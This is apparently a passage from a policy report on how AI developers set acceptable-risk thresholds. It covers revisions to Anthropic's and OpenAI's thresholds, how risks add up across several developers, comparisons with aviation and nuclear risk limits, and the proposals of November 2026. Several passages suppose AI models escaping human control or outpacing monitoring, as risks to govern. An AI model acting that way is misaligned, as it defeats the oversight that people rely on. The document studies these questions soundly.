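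A pause by one company could still indirectly increase the danger of losing control of AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful company's models add a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe and a careless rival's add 0.5%. If the careful company pauses and the rival's risk doesn't change, the total falls from 0.6% to 0.5%. If the rival instead gains customers and money, speeds up and adds 0.7%, the total rises to 0.7%. The pause makes the world less safe only if it increases the rival's risk by more than the 0.1 points it removes. Anthropic's argument depends on that comparison, but its policy estimates neither the risk a pause would remove nor the risk it would add.

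The main objection to measuring risk relative to competitors is that it could erode standards across the industry, as Stelling and colleagues warned after finding that several companies do it. If every company follows OpenAI's rule and knows exactly how protective its rivals are, each can lower its standards only to just above those of the least careful company, whose own decisions then set the standard for everyone.

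Companies don't know exactly how protective their rivals are, and underestimating a rival can lead them to weaken their own safeguards. Suppose two companies each stop 90% of attacks, each underestimates the other by ten percentage points, and each is willing to relax to one point above what it thinks the other stops. The first thinks its rival stops 80%, so it relaxes to 81%. The rival thinks the first now stops 71%, so it relaxes to 72%. The first then thinks the rival stops 62% and relaxes to 63%. Neither company was careless at the start, and each always believed it was the more protective. Reliable evidence about safeguards would prevent this, which is a good reason for outside audits even if nobody agrees on an acceptable level of risk.

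Mowshowitz raises a different objection in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He credits Anthropic with announcing in advance that it would not keep its old promises, but argues that people had relied on them and that breaking them makes future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. This is a serious problem for the defence, because Anthropic proposes to solve a collective action problem through collective action, which requires companies to believe one another's promises. Mowshowitz reports that Karnofsky, who set out the case for if-then commitments in 2024, supported the revision and now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake.

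In a second post, Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic presents its recommendations as what the industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low. By that reasoning, if Anthropic does less than it recommends, the result is not safe enough. Anthropic could reply that it never claimed otherwise, since its policy commits it to acknowledging when its models pose significant absolute risks. That reply would be honest, but it would concede that the company may knowingly proceed at a level of risk it considers too high for the world.

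### Revisions to the thresholds

A developer can also change its accepted risk by rewriting the threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments between versions without a clear justification, and that outsiders cannot tell sensible adaptation from weakening unless the company records its changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic appears most often in the list below because it keeps such a record, so its frequency there is not evidence that it has changed its rules more than its rivals have.

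In October 2024 Anthropic dropped its 2023 rule that a model able to copy itself and survive on its own, as measured by the five-task test, automatically required stricter safeguards. Reaching that level would instead lead to further evaluation and faster preparation of those safeguards, because Anthropic no longer thought that such abilities, at the level it had first considered, justified its third level of protection. It also dropped its sixfold margin in computing power, saying that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a margin should be. It admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin. Anthropic replaced the fixed margin with "informal estimates", so the margin can shrink without another revision.

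| Revision | Old rule | New rule | Stated reason | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | No separate threshold for help to state weapons programmes | New threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" moderately resourced state programmes | To clarify which capabilities need more than the third level of protection | Fell on paper |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A limit on releasing highly persuasive models | No persuasion threshold | Other policies, such as limits on political campaigning, would cover the danger | Rose on paper; in practice, cannot be told |
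| Anthropic, May 2025 | Third-level security excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It excludes all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse is likelier to come through its users | Rose, slightly if the reasoning is right |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | AI that doubles the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities | Readers had found the wording ambiguous | Higher than under the stricter reading |
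| Anthropic, May 2026 | Help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" making novel weapons | A model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce world-class expertise | To "better track the threat model of concern" | Probably rose |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No clear answer if AI speeds up research while overall progress is steady or slowing | The threshold is not met in that case | The threshold should capture the start of self-reinforcing acceleration | Rose for that case |

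The change to the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons affects what kind of help counts. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* gives the earlier wording and reports that Anthropic called the revision a clarification. As an invented example, suppose a well-funded team has a 1% chance of designing and using such a weapon, or 10% if it recruits one of the few leading specialists. A model that raised the chance from 1% to 4% would help the team a great deal, and could easily have crossed the earlier threshold, which was defined by help to expert-backed teams. It would fall short of the new threshold because it would not replace the specialist. On these figures, a developer could now treat a model that added almost nine percentage points as below the threshold.

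If Anthropic always read the old wording as requiring a substitute for the specialist, the revision changed nothing in practice. The protections for non-novel weapons also still apply to a model that reaches that lower threshold. The revision postpones only the extra work that Anthropic attaches to novel weapons, which includes extending its protections to more kinds of use and identifying for policymakers the most worrying routes to such a weapon.

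Anthropic reworded its research threshold twice in 2026. The February wording could have meant doubling either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic confirmed that it meant the pace. Productivity is much easier to double, because progress also depends on computing power and on experiments that take time to run. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews for METR's November assessment, employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, employees had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. Even if they had overstated the earlier figure threefold, their productivity would have doubled, and Anthropic would have met a productivity threshold months before it met the actual one.

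The pace is harder to judge. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2.

Under the July revision, AI tools also do not meet Anthropic's threshold if they only offset a slowdown in progress. For example, if a chip shortage halved the pace of progress and AI tools then doubled it, the threshold would not be met, although the tools would be doing as much for research as they would in a year of doubled progress. Anthropic reasons that the trend might continue instead of accelerating. That is sensible if the worry is that safeguards will fall behind, since the company has as much time to prepare as before. It is less sensible if the worry is what such capable models could do inside the company, because they are just as capable whether progress doubles or only returns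 to normal. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Developers may not have intended any of these revisions to accept more risk, and a better description of a danger can make a policy safer even if fewer models meet that description. But a reader who knows only that a model is "below the threshold" has to check which version the developer means.

### Adding the risks of several developers

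Even if every developer published a reliable figure, the public's total risk would not simply be the sum. Suppose five developers each release a model like the one past the threshold in the earlier table of invented numbers, with safeguards that stop 90% of attempts. Each model alone adds a 0.2% yearly chance of a very deadly attack, but the total depends on how the risks are related.

| How the five risks are related | Combined yearly risk |
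|---|---|
| Separate dangers, such as each company losing control of its own model | 1.0% |
| Same attackers, and anyone who defeats one company's safeguards can defeat them all | 0.2% |
| Same attackers, and each company's safeguards fail independently | 0.8% |

Loss of control mostly belongs in the first row, since one company's systems can fail without another's failing. If the companies train their models in similar ways, one shared flaw could affect several at once. The chance of at least one failure would then be lower than the sum of the companies' individual risks, but simultaneous failures would be more likely.

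For misuse, models are partly substitutes, because an attacker needs good advice from only one of them. Competition can still add risk, as the third row shows, because it gives attackers more chances to get advice of the same quality. Someone with a 10% chance of getting past each of five companies' safeguards has a 41% chance of getting past at least one.

The second row shows a problem with relying on marginal risk. If any one of the five companies withdrew its model, attackers would use another, and the remaining models would still add a 0.2% chance of a very deadly attack each year. Each company could therefore truthfully report that its marginal risk, compared with the others, is zero, and the five reports would add up to zero. If each company instead measured its model against a world without AI, the reports would add up to 1%, five times the actual risk. Only a joint estimate for all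 five models gives the correct total.

Such an estimate requires a shared baseline, which Ziosi and colleagues say the industry lacks. Developers also rarely add up the different risks of a single model. Ziosi and colleagues note that, under their frameworks, developers decide on each risk separately and tend to leave the overall judgement implicit, and that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Adding cyberattack losses in dollars to pandemic deaths is difficult within one company, and harder across companies that choose different dangers and define severe harm differently.

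No organisation is responsible for adding up the risk that all developers together accept. The EU's AI Office may come closest, because the companies that follow the European code send it their unredacted frameworks and their reasons for accepting each risk. But each company's duties under the code concern its own models. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with competitors only if the company has already judged the industry's risk to be high and uses that judgement to justify its own decision.

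Obstacles to such oversight appeared even when an outside group examined just one company. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Adding up the industry's risk would require similar access to every company at once, including the information each one most wants to keep from the others.

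## What other industries accept, and whether AI developers should state a number

Unlike AI developers, regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and factories have used stated risk limits for decades, and critics of AI companies often cite those limits as the standard the companies should meet. Many such comparisons go wrong because the limits have different units. Some apply to an hour of flight and others to a year at one site. Some restrict one person's chance of dying, while others restrict accidents that kill many people at once.

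### Limits and their units

The best-known figure comes from American aviation. As Koessler and colleagues report, a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators derived this from accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once in every million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them, so regulators limited new designs to one such accident in ten million hours. They then assumed that about 100 different failures could bring an aircraft down and allotted each one a hundredth of that limit.

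The one-in-a-billion limit therefore applies to a single type of failure in a single hour of flight. If the world's airliners fly 100 million hours a year and one type of failure occurs at exactly that rate, it will cause about one crash every ten years. If all 100 types occur at that rate, they will cause about ten crashes a year.

| Field | Harm | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft design, United States | One type of failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion | per flight-hour |
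| Nuclear plants, United Kingdom | Death of a particular member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000; broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million | per year, per plant |
| Nuclear plants, United Kingdom | Accident that kills 100 or more people | Upper target 1 in 100,000; lower target 1 in 10 million | per year, per site |
| Major industrial sites, United Kingdom | Accident that kills 50 or more people | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 | per year, per site |
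| Highway bridges, United States | Failure of a main structural part | About 1 in 4,300 | over 75 years |

When an individual's risk of death falls between the two British bounds, a nuclear operator must keep reducing it until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Engineers call this "as low as reasonably practicable". The bridge figure looks the loosest in the table because it covers 75 years. It comes to about one in 320,000 per year.

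Regulators usually require deadlier accidents to be less likely, though they disagree on how much less likely. Dutch planners long used a rule of thumb that an accident with ten times as many deaths had to be a hundred times less likely. The limit was one in 100,000 per year for an accident with ten deaths and one in ten million per year for one with 100 deaths.

### One person's risk and a mass-casualty event

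In Righetti's main scenario, AI adds about 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, and an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average. The British bound of one in 10,000 applies to a particular person's yearly chance of dying, which is much lower than the chance of an epidemic because most people would survive one. An average epidemic would kill one in 3,200 of the world's eight billion people, so AI adds 0.9% divided by 3,200, or about one in 360,000, to a particular person's yearly chance of dying. This is 36 times below the British bound, but nearly three times above the level that the British regulator considers broadly acceptable.

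Used alone, the limit on each person's risk of death would permit far too much. A one in 10,000 yearly chance of death for each of eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year, the same as a 32% yearly chance of such an epidemic. An individual limit does not depend on how many people face the risk together, so regulators set separate limits for large accidents, and one of those is a fairer comparison.

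| Comparison | AI figure per year | British nuclear figure per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic against the limit for one person's death (invalid) | 0.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 90 times over |
| One person's chance of dying against the limit for one person's death | 1 in 360,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 36 times under |
| Chance of an epidemic against the target for accidents that kill 100 or more | 0.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 900 times over |

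The five estimates of the risk added by a ten-point rise in novices' success ranged from one in 500 to one in 110 per year, so even the lowest would be 200 times the target for large accidents.

That multiple is still questionable because the British target applies to one nuclear site, while an AI model can affect the whole world. The world has about 120 times Britain's population, and multiplying the target by 120 would give 0.12% a year. Righetti's figure is about 7.5 times that, and the lowest of the five estimates is a little less than twice that. This adjustment is generous to AI, since it treats an epidemic that kills millions as no worse than an accident that kills 100. Correcting for that brings back the disagreement about how fast a limit should tighten as the death toll rises. If the expected number of deaths stays constant, the British figure for industrial sites becomes one in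 a million per year at 10,000 deaths. The Dutch rule gives one in 100 billion, a probability that nobody could estimate for an AI model or anything else.

### How far the comparison supports the critics

Critics who collect limits from many industries usually conclude that people accept a far higher chance of human extinction from AI than any regulator would allow for a single death. Their arithmetic is sound for extinction, because if everyone dies, each person's chance of dying equals the chance of the event. An AI system with a one in 1,000 yearly chance of causing extinction would exceed the British limit on individual risk tenfold. The limits on large accidents would be stricter still.

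The argument is weaker for smaller catastrophes, because a list of industries with numerical limits leaves out the dangers for which nobody has set one. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly one person in 6,700, which is a higher risk than a British nuclear plant may impose on anyone. People accept the risk of travel at least partly by choice, unlike the risk of an engineered pandemic, but the road figure is still evidence that societies tolerate more risk than their strictest regulators allow.

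The limits also apply to calculated risks. An engineer calculates a bridge's chance of failure from known distributions of traffic and steel strength, but many real collapses have causes that the calculation leaves out, such as a design error or a ship hitting a pier. If an AI developer calculated a one in a million risk, that would be much weaker evidence than the same figure from a bridge designer, because engineers can check the designer's method against thousands of comparable bridges.

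The critics can fairly take from other industries the practice of writing the limit down. Koessler and colleagues observe that a company could state a risk threshold in words, such as "only proceed if risk is deemed low", but that regulators seem to do so very rarely. In AI, thresholds are nearly always stated in words, including in the European code's criteria for acceptable risk.

### Working from a number to a threshold

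Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first define a risk threshold, then use it to help set capability thresholds, and finally rely mainly on those capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. To set the capability thresholds, the company needs a risk model for each path to harm, which it uses to identify the capability at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold and the safeguards that would bring it back under.

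If the company limited the chance of an epidemic to one in 10,000 per year, for example, the rise in novices' success at which it had to act would be too small for any practical trial to detect. It would instead look for a test, perhaps a set of questions about virology experiments, that a model ought to fail if it were too weak to provide that much help. Its staff would then check test results rather than the probability. But the company would have a record of why it chose the threshold, and if new evidence doubled the estimated number of attackers, it would know that the threshold had to change.

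American nuclear regulators already use risk limits in this indirect way. Their goal is for living near a plant to raise a person's ordinary risk of accidental death by no more than 0.1%, and they use it mainly to decide which safety measures plants must have. Setting a limit relative to existing risk avoids some of the problems with units. In Righetti's scenario, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%, an increase of 600%.

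Koessler and colleagues expect several advantages from first setting a number for acceptable risk. A company can then compare dangers. If its biological threshold allows a one in 200 chance of 10,000 deaths and its cyber threshold allows a one in 20,000 chance of the same toll, it should probably move some safety staff from cyber to biology. Setting the number first also makes it harder for a company to decide what is acceptable after seeing the result, when a finished model is waiting for release. Finally, it lets the company replace a safeguard with a better one, whereas a rule that names the safeguard may keep a poor early choice in place.

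To choose a number, a company would still have to make value judgements about which scenarios the limit covers, how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. Because risk estimates are so poor, Koessler and colleagues want the number to inform the capability threshold but not determine it. This makes the proposal easier to adopt, but a company could also ignore its published limit of one in 10,000 by citing other considerations for a threshold that allows a risk of one in 100.

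*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in June 2025, presents the results of a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It proposes sorting AI systems by expected harm into tiers such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". In its illustration, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might both be unacceptable. Each tier has safeguards, some of which can move a system into a lower tier. Under the proposal, a developer should not deploy a system if no safeguards can bring it down to an acceptable tier.

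A developer would repeat the sorting from before a model's main training until after its release. It would use numbers where data allow. Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity the most promising case for this, because companies already report incidents and small harms are likely to appear before large ones. Elsewhere, the developer would write out a set of harmful scenarios, with the top tier for a scenario that happens in full and lower tiers for partial signs of it. If it could not do that either, it would use capability thresholds.

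This order of preference is reasonable, but it sets the least definite limits on the worst dangers. Caputo and colleagues think the severity of losing control of an AI system is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. That risk would probably be assessed with the scenario method, in which a developer that waits for the first partial signs accepts whatever chance there is that the full disaster follows before it can react. The proposal also leaves open where the boundaries between tiers should fall. To find out what society would accept, they suggest surveying the people affected or inferring their preferences from past behaviour, though Starr's results from the second method proved very sensitive to assumptions.

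Earlier in 2025, Campos had led a more mechanical scheme at SaferAI, and the audit of the twelve frameworks took its scoring standard from that scheme. A company states its risk tolerance and then translates it into pairs of indicators. One indicator measures the danger from the model, such as its score on a test of hacking skill, and the other measures the safeguards, such as the share of attacks they stop. Whenever the first passes a set level, the second has to reach a matching level. The company chooses both levels to keep the risk within its tolerance.

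The formula for accepted risk shows what such pairs would look like. With two attempted attacks a year, the safeguards would have to stop these shares of attempts:

| Rise in an attacker's chance of success | Safeguards needed for a tolerance of 0.2% a year | Safeguards needed for a tolerance of 0.01% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | None | 95% |
| 1 point | 90% | 99.5% |
| 5 points | 98% | 99.9% |

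Such a table shows what a stricter tolerance requires and what happens when a model improves. The figures in the right-hand column are hard to prove. To be fairly confident that safeguards stop 99.9% of attempts, a tester would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a single success, and real attackers learn from each attempt, so their attempts aren't independent.

Karnofsky's approach is closer to the companies' own. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Karnofsky (2024) sets out criteria for choosing a "tripwire", his word for a capability threshold. He notes that the companies had published their thresholds without explaining how they arrived at them. He thinks a good tripwire is connected to a plausible way of causing harm, might be reached fairly soon, calls for safeguards that are hard to put in place,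 and is specific enough to guide the design of a demanding test. He also looked for either a "nontrivial likelihood" of a catastrophe with more than $100 billion in damage or a "substantial likelihood" of one with more than $10 billion.

The damage has to remain that large after society responds. A model that is very good at fraud might not qualify, because the first losses would lead banks to spend more on detection. Karnofsky lists six tripwires, including advising a non-expert on a weapon of mass destruction, greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a state with moderate resources, and automating AI research.

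He gives no figures for the two likelihoods, but he gives a principle for deriving them: safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of delaying the model's benefits. Safeguards that cost $1 billion a year and remove the whole danger would be justified if the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe were above 1%, or the chance of a $10 billion one were above 10%. If they cost $10 billion a year, the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe would have to be above 10%, and no $10 billion danger could justify them.

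The test therefore tolerates more risk as models become more valuable, because delaying them gives up more value. An economist might think this is correct, but people who bear the risk and get little of the value probably would not. The public reaction to a 10% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster would not depend much on the model's profitability. Karnofsky accepts that judgement calls about likelihood and risk tolerance will "inevitably play a large role", and he wants the general public to have a say in them.

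### Objections to stating a number

Whether a risk estimate is reliable enough to guide a decision depends on where the company sets its limit, although the usual objection is that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to compare with any limit. In the invented biological example, the central estimate is 0.2% a year and the 90% range runs from one in 27,000 to one in ten. If the company's tolerance is one in 10,000, there is about an 89% chance that the true risk is above it, so the company knows what to do despite the enormous range. If its tolerance is 1%, the chance is about 25%, and the company has to gather better evidence or decide how sure it needs to be. Without a stated limit, a company cannot tell whether its estimate is good enough to settle the decision.

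The objection is much stronger for loss of control, because even the inputs for such a range are missing. A company could still publish its tolerance for that risk and admit that it cannot show whether it stays within it. Doing so would be uncomfortable, which is some evidence that the number would be informative.

A second worry is that a numerical limit gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues list this among the main drawbacks, and it's a serious one because estimates are easy to bias. An analyst who halves three uncertain inputs that are multiplied together lowers the result eightfold, even if each input stays within the range experts consider plausible. Aviation had a similar problem when Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would correct a fault in the 737 MAX's flight-control software within seconds, and so rated the fault as less than catastrophic.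 The one-in-a-billion limit therefore did not apply to it, and two crashes killed 346 people.

Capability thresholds have the same problem. A company can test a model with weak prompts, or decide that a rise in novices' success isn't "significant", and an outsider will find either choice harder to dispute than a low figure for attempts per year. The remedy in both cases is an independent check of the work. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that this will be enough for written risk assessments. He welcomes them but does not see how a law could specify one that a determined company would find hard to game.

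A nuclear plant only produces electricity, whereas a general-purpose model might both speed up medical research and help criminals. A limit on harm alone could therefore block the release of a model that would prevent more deaths than it caused. Caputo and colleagues agree that benefits may outweigh some increases in risk, but think benefits are currently too hard to measure for a proper comparison.

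A company rarely has to weigh all of a model's benefits against all of its risks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would save 10,000 lives a year through better medicine and cause 2,000 expected deaths by helping terrorists. The model looks worth releasing. But if a filter on dangerous biology would prevent 1,800 of the deaths and mean 100 fewer lives saved, the company should add the filter. The other 9,900 lives would be saved either way, so they don't affect that choice. The British rule of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable works in the same way. It also sets an upper limit on risk that benefits normally cannot justify exceeding, because the people who gain are often not the people at risk.

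Some people rightly object that a company has no mandate to choose how much danger the public should bear, which is why Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds. Regulators can also consult the public and consider fairness. The American nuclear regulator consulted the public before it set its safety goals, and American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, a judgement about fairness that no calculation of total deaths would produce. But a regulator has no mandate over people in other countries, whom an epidemic could also harm.

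The objection does not justify giving no number, though. A company could publish a provisional figure, say whom it consulted, and promise to adopt a regulator's figure once there is one.

Company lawyers are most likely to object that stating a number would expose the company to liability. If a developer writes that it accepts a one in 1,000 yearly chance of a pandemic and a pandemic follows, plaintiffs will quote the sentence. American companies have reason to fear this. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford over a fire in a Pinto, after hearing that the company had known of cheap improvements to the fuel system and left them out to save money. The judge reduced the award to $3.5 million. A published limit would also give officials something definite to enforce, because California forbids large developers from making materially false statements about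 their compliance with their own frameworks.

But a developer without a number would still face the lawsuit. Its lawyers would have to explain why a company that warned the world about engineered pandemics had never estimated the chance of contributing to one, which may sound no better to a jury. A limit set by government would help, because a company that met it could point to a public standard, as aircraft makers do. That protection would be incomplete if the law followed Amodei's view. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that AI companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. Companies could also give their figure only to a regulator, though the public would then learn nothing from it directly.

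### What experts on thresholds prefer

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* provides the fullest evidence on what specialists think. Researchers from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI ran the survey in September and October 2024. It asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part and 116 finished.

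| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| A company whose system exceeds a risk threshold should examine it further before deployment | 1.49 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
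| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The respondents rejected letting companies set their own thresholds, as they do now, more firmly than anything else they were asked about. They also did not want governments to decide alone, and generally preferred that several groups decide together. Their dislike of a single risk threshold fits practice in other industries, where one regulator may have different limits for individual deaths and for large accidents.

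Respondents were much less sure whether thresholds should be quantitative, or at least give ranges of values. On this question, 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed, a larger neutral share than for any other statement. This is weak evidence of their views on probabilities of harm, because the statement covered every kind of threshold, including limits on computing power, which are numerical by nature. In a separate public consultation with 45 participants, 13 discussed risk thresholds, and one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

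Koessler and colleagues advise companies to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. Survey respondents from outside the private sector agreed with this on average (0.70), while those in the private sector were neutral (−0.08). The private-sector group had only about 25 people, but the gap is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Not everyone in that group worked for an AI developer. The survey's lead author, Jonas Schuett, also co-wrote the proposal, and the questionnaire had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea. Respondents answered before most companies had published a framework, and some may have changed their minds since.

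### The proposals of 30 November 2026

Two years later, on 30 November 2026, the leaders of two of the largest developers asked for common limits. Amodei published five principles for legislation, and a few hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits for the whole industry.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow. OpenAI also proposes requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, it wants the test to be whether developers can monitor what their models are doing, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. According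 to A News, a Turkish broadcaster, the plan builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

OpenAI would define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as someone choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. Like computing power, perplexity is easy for a company to measure but only indirectly related to harm. According to Infocom, a Greek technology site, Pachocki concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own figures, but they come from internal code that outsiders cannot use to check them.

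The proposal does not state an acceptable risk. OpenAI writes that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future, but this does not establish a tolerance of zero, because every developer would make the same choice if the surrender were certain. The hard case is a system with a one in 1,000 chance of escaping control. For that case, the proposal refers only to "sufficient" safeguards, and interpreting that standard will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". The proposal leaves to society the question of how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but society could answer that question about capability without deciding what chance of disaster it would accept.

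Amodei is more specific about who should have power over developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies with access like an employee's, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and safety standards that rise with a model's capability. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), his proposal would let authorities stop a company from releasing a model, training it or using it internally if it posed a risk that society could not accept, or if it reached a certain capability without matching safeguards. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

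Amodei paired the principles with voluntary steps. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January and is trying out a 14-day version of the waiting period. It described the postponement as a precaution, not a response to any security incident, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

Amodei does not attach a figure to "unacceptable" either. He writes that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, but that with the right choices "we can make them very small". He rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster, because people's decisions change the odds. That is a good reason to distrust a single forecast such as his own 25%, but not to leave out a limit, since engineers set limits for risks that their decisions can change. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that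 nobody could build AI safely, but two people at the company could sincerely disagree about how small the chance of disaster has to be for "safely" to apply.

Other critics objected to the idea of managing the risk at all. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI, replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". A ban removes the need to choose an acceptable probability only for the systems it covers. Officials would still have to decide how likely a system must be to escape control before it counts as too powerful.

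Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that to improve the chances of a law. If Congress adopted Amodei's wording, an agency would have to decide what "unacceptable" means the first time it reviewed a dangerous model. If the agency set the limit at a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic, it would, by Righetti's figures, allow a model that raised novices' success by just under ten points. The same model would be 900 times over the limit if the agency used the British nuclear target for accidents that kill 100 people.
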